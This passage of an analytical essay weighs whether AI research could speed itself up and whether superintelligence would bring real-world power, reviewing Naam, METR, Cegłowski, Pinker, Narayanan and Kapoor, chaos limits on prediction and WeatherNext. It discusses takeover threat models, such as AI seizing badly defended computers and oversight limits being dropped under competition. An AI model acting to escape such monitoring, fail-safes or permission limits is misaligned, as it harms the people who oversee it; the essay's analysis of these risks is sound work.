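Some of his evidence concerns how little research AI can do alone. Even on internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models finished only 86 per cent without help. Anthropic's own chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none autonomously. These figures are good evidence that the loop isn't yet closed. They are much weaker evidence about r, which describes what would happen once AI did all the work. The figures were also changing fast.

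Naam's argument from diminishing returns is more important, because it would still apply if AI did everything. He develops part of it in a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* More efficient software lets a laboratory run more AI agents. Naam argues from experiments that adding agents gets many problems solved faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise predicts increasing repetition as laboratories add agents and computing power, with progress that looks closer to linear than exponential.

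This challenges the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Suppose twice as many agents do only 1.4 times as much useful research because they duplicate each other's work. The dividing line then moves from r = 1 to r = 2. With Forethought's middle value of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take about 26 per cent longer than the last, instead of 11 per cent less.

A laboratory can also use its efficiency gains to train a better model instead of running twice as many copies of the same one, and one excellent researcher may accomplish more than a crowd of average ones. Naam's experiments with many copies of existing models don't measure the effect of a better model. That effect is also the hardest part of the loop to quantify, because it again raises the question of how much better one researcher is than another.

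The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI research will stay difficult for AI for long. Noahpinion quotes his argument that it resembles the mathematics AI is good at, in which a system finds many easy gains through persistence. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison is good for ideas that a small experiment can test, but weaker for those that need a large training run, because checking a proof takes far fewer resources.

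Noahpinion also lists Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has made that argument out of date, at least for Anthropic, whose unreleased models showed faster progress than its public ones. Zvi points out that anyone looking only at released models could still have argued in the autumn that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. But Naam's claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself could be true even if METR's figure is exactly right.

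### Why twice the pace is compatible with a low r

If a laboratory's researchers suddenly get tools that double their effort, progress immediately doubles in speed, whatever r is, but r affects whether it then speeds up or slows down. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every 12 months and the next doubling takes six. If effort then rises only in step with efficiency, the doubling after that takes about four months when r is 2 and 12 months when r is 0.5. When r is 0.5, the laboratory is therefore back at its old pace, and the following doubling takes two years.

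METR compared one period with another, so it measured a single change of pace. To show that r is above 1, researchers would have to see several doublings in a row, each taking less time than the last, without a growing supply of chips or staff to explain the speedup. Even if r is 0.5, efficiency can double every year as long as cumulative research effort quadruples every year, which companies can manage for a while by hiring and buying computers.

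Computing power also complicates the comparison. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing faster than its models' capabilities. METR answered part of this objection by ruling out a faster rise in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But a steady rise was still contributing to progress both before and after October 2025, whereas r describes what software research could achieve with the same chips.

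Allowing for this could make the software result more impressive. If half of the old pace came from extra computing and that half stayed the same, the other half must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 for the total to reach 1.9, which would make software progress 2.8 times as fast. But if Anthropic also had many more chips for experiments, some of that gain came from the chips.

AI was also still taking over research tasks. METR heard that it mostly assisted Anthropic's staff, and Bot Mutiny reports that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If AI goes from doing half of the work to doing nine-tenths, the maximum speed-up rises from twofold to tenfold, so progress can accelerate for a time because AI is taking over more tasks. That effect ends when no tasks are left to take over, and only then would the loop depend on r alone.

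METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and it warned of a significant risk that progress would speed up again. It wasn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its understanding of them had changed several times as it learned more. If the pace does rise again, the most useful figure to publish would be how much computing and AI labour went into each improvement. Without it, a second doubling would be nearly as hard to interpret as the first.

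## Would greater intelligence bring greater power?

Even if AI research sped itself up until machines far surpassed people at almost every kind of thinking, the machines would still have to act through computers, laboratories, factories and people. Several critics argue that this limits what any mind can do, however intelligent.

### Cats, emus and wishes

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski makes the objection with jokes. His *Superintelligence*, a talk given in Zagreb and published on Idle Words in 2016, begins with a generous account of the premises he thinks Bostrom's argument needs. One is that intelligence probably has some limit, but there is no reason to assume people are near it. Someone who had only seen cheetahs, he says, might think nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can.

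Global Nerdy's *Maciej Ceglowski’s reassuring arguments* quotes several of his replies. In one, Stephen Hawking, one of the most brilliant people then alive, wants to get his cat into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski adds that Einstein, whom he describes as burly, would do no better by force. Another example is from the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out emus to help struggling farmers, but the birds scattered and the army lost.

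Cegłowski's examples are weaker than they sound. Hawking was almost completely paralysed, and other cat owners manage with food or a towel. People also decide where cats live, what they eat and whether they breed, without persuading any of them. Western Australia paid bounties on more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934, two years after the army gave up. In each case the cleverer side fails at one task with one method, but does much better with more time and other methods. Cegłowski is right, though, that intelligence may achieve very little without hands, tools or time.

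Steven Pinker makes a more general charge in a 2018 article, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He says people who fear a superintelligence treat intelligence as a "wish-granting potion" that can solve any problem if the dose is large enough. In his view, a mind has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them, and running an algorithm faster is no substitute. He quotes Ramez Naam's example of an AI that instantly designs a better chip for itself, and then has to wait for somebody to build the factory. (Smil's figures on power stations support the same point.)

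Pinker also wrote that an AI without human cooperation would be an "impotent brain in a vat", and that the slightest change in a game's scoring rules would defeat the programs of the time. Both remarks are now out of date, because developers have connected AI systems to the internet and to their own companies' software, and the best systems can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. But his argument about testing matters most here, and it doesn't depend on how good the systems of 2018 were.

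### Tools, permission and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate should be about power instead of intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, but modern humans can alter the planet's climate. That power comes from knowledge and tools, and AI is another tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and don't expect AI alone to be meaningfully more capable than those people.

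The usual reply to doubts that intelligence brings power is that humans displaced other species without being stronger than them. But for most of the past 300,000 years people were few and had little effect on the planet, so intelligence clearly wasn't enough on its own. Intelligence does seem to have been necessary, since chimpanzees had the same time and built nothing comparable. Our ancestors also had to discover everything for themselves, whereas an AI system can start with most of what people have written down.

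A machine would mainly lack access to the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep that access limited. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from becoming powerful, using methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the permissions its task requires.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the argument that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide therefore gives little attention to recursive self-improvement. But it acknowledges in a footnote that its whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

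The external limits on an AI's power are of two kinds. Some hold whatever anyone decides, and greater intelligence doesn't remove them. A five-year drug trial, for example, still takes five years. Others are choices, such as a rule that a person must approve every payment over a certain size. These last only as long as people maintain them, and a company may abandon such a rule if its competitors do. The more useful AI becomes, the more tempted people will be to drop these limits.

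Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people are already close to the limit at some important tasks. They concede that a chess player working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it, but think this is because chess rewards speed. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of the error in such tasks may be irreducible. If a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster who picks that candidate will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

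Scott Alexander objected that people evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that the claim is about trained teams with modern data and tools, and that better polling would move the limit. This answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that such teams are near the limit, which would have to be measured in each field.

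### Has intelligence been good for humans?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether humans are a successful species. He judges a biological strategy by how long its lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. When an asteroid killed about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small size, a varied diet, and living in burrows or water helped animals survive, but palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the advantages. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction today because they breed more slowly.

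His final argument is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the species that uses it. Humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years, and may yet destroy themselves with those weapons or with an engineered disease.

The comparison of ages is unfair. *Homo sapiens* is one species, while horseshoe crabs are a group of species and cyanobacteria a far larger group. A species that appeared 300,000 years ago also can't have lasted 450 million years, however robust it is, and Klotz himself says it is too early to judge. He also chose lineages that survived, but most species without general intelligence have died out too. None of the animals in past mass extinctions could have seen an asteroid coming. Klotz calls it speculative that a more intelligent species would do better, but astronomers already track asteroids, and in 2022 NASA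 changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

The argument about self-made threats is stronger, but it supports the view that intelligence brings power. A species can destroy itself with nuclear weapons only if its intelligence has already given it enormous power. Klotz accepts that intelligence brings such power over decades and centuries, but he doubts that it is good for a species in the long run. That doubt gives no reason to expect intelligent machines to be weak, though it is a reason for caution about building them.

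### Why prediction gets expensive

Plans depend on predictions, and some things are very hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an idealised case, in which a ball bounces between three round disks. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of where we expected, it leaves at a different angle, and the gap widens as it travels. For disks of radius R that are a distance L apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least

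2L / R

With a radius of 2 centimetres and a distance of 5, that is a factor of five. Once the uncertainty is as large as a disk's radius, we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it:

| Uncertainty at launch | Bounces until it reaches about 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Knowing the ball's position to within the width of an atom rather than a millimetre requires ten million times the precision, but extends the prediction by only ten bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out much greater precision, so no mind, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path for long.

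The atmosphere is chaotic too. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, keeping the forecast useful for ten more days would require starting measurements 32 times as accurate. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on better data. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that detailed forecasts would fail after about two weeks even if the initial errors were tiny.

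Nobody knows exactly how far ahead the weather can be forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts of past weather to at least 33 days. But the researchers adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the forecast's error, which required knowing what the weather went on to do. The adjusted conditions improved a different AI model's forecasts less, so some of the adjustment had probably corrected the first model's faults. AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

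Heninger and Johnson think chaos also makes people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and if whole brains do, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone would respond. They say this is unresolved. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details aren't. An advertiser, for example, needs to know how many people will respond, not which ones.

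A capable agent can also avoid relying on predictions it can't make. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp to keep it out of the chaotic part of the table. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says an AI could likewise look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that control can replace prediction. For example, a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough makes it stand upright.

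The same essay observes that people also face chaos and have still built a civilisation. A critic therefore has to show that people have already found most of what is predictable in the world, which is much harder to defend than the claim that some things are unpredictable.

### An extra day of warning

Hurricane forecasting, a classic case of prediction under chaos, provided a partial test of that claim in 2026. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its WeatherNext model could give an extra day of warning. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as reliable as older models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this gain to about a decade of ordinary progress. Google DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric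 data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. The model divides the atmosphere much more coarsely than traditional high-resolution models, and researchers only partly understand why it works so well.

DeepMind's model also did well in use. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that it was predicting storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes Hurricane Isaias in October. Conventional models first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

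So human experts and their models had not been close to the limit, even in a field famous for chaos. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections, but it is a reason to distrust any impression that experts have got nearly everything out of the data. But the gain was only a day, as one would expect if returns are logarithmic. A forecast also can't change the storm, so an extra day saves lives only if officials issue a warning and people have somewhere to go.

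### Knowledge that takes years to get

WeatherNext could learn from decades of existing records. Where there are no such records, somebody has to run experiments. As in Luuk's model, a more intelligent researcher can choose better ideas to test but still has to wait for the results. If a drug trial takes five years and one candidate in ten works, always picking a working candidate cuts the average search from 50 years to five. Greater intelligence can't reduce that further unless the trial gets shorter.

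Narayanan and Kapoor compare the chess program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better experience to learn from. AlphaZero needed a few hours because it could play against itself, while the cars needed more than two decades because each round took place on real roads and had to be safe enough to attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to restrict experiments on patients and economies in a similar way, and think they should. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which a system may have to learn separately in each one.

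AI could make hypotheses much easier to produce without making the tests any faster. Testing would then become the bottleneck, as we would expect from Pinker's argument, and untested hypotheses would pile up. But a laboratory that can run only ten experiments will probably learn more if it can test the best ten of 100 hypotheses than if it has only ten, provided that it can tell which are best.

### Copies and rivals

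An AI's owners can run many copies of it, whereas Cegłowski imagines only one genius and one cat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that the leading laboratories' effective workforces would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Copies could also learn the unwritten habits of thousands of organisations at once, if the organisations let them in, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's point that each organisation's habits have to be learned separately. But running more copies would not shorten a trial that has to last five years.

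Gaining power over other people also requires only doing better than one's rivals, not coming close to what is physically possible. Suppose one shipping company can predict a storm's path three days ahead and its competitor only two. Neither can see a month ahead, but the first can reroute its ships and book space in a safe port before the second knows there is a problem. Gwern argues that small advantages like this can accumulate over many rounds. A low ceiling on what is possible therefore restricts what anyone can do about the weather or a disease much more than it restricts a more intelligent competitor's ability to win.

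But the advantage disappears if rivals get the same tools. Google DeepMind publicly released WeatherNext's code and trained model, so any weather agency or shipping company can now use them.

In computer security, greater ability can produce results quickly. Williams notes that AI found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software in 2026. An attacker who finds such a flaw can try to exploit it at once, without first running a trial or building a factory. But defenders can use equally good AI to find and repair the same flaws first. An attacker who controls a company's computers also doesn't necessarily control the company, which could shut them down.

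### Where ability turns quickly into results

The examples differ mainly in how soon an attempt produces a clear answer, and in what stands in the way after that:

| Domain | Time to learn whether an attempt worked | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Seconds to days | Computing power |
| Attacking computer networks | Seconds to hours | Defenders, who can also use AI |
| Weather forecasting | Days, but with decades of past records to learn from | Chaos and the accuracy of measurements |
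| New medicines | Years | Trials on people |
| Chip factories and power stations | Years | Construction, materials and money |
| Wars and elections | Months to years, with few repeats | Chance and other people's choices |

In the first two rows, a machine can fail thousands of times with little consequence, and it needs almost nothing from the physical world except computers. Greater intelligence should bring results there almost as soon as it exists. In medicine and construction, greater intelligence improves the choice of what to try, but each trial takes as long as before. Wars and elections are the hardest to judge. A small advantage might decide one, but they are too few and depend too much on luck for even a very intelligent agent to be confident of winning.

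Money earned in the fast domains can also pay for work in the slow ones. A company whose AI earned a great deal from software could fund a hundred drug trials at once, or build a chip factory. The first results would still take years, but there could be many of them. A forecast about superintelligence should therefore specify both a domain and a period. A superintelligence could plausibly take over thousands of badly defended computers in a day, but ending malaria in a month is much less plausible, because somebody would still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine.
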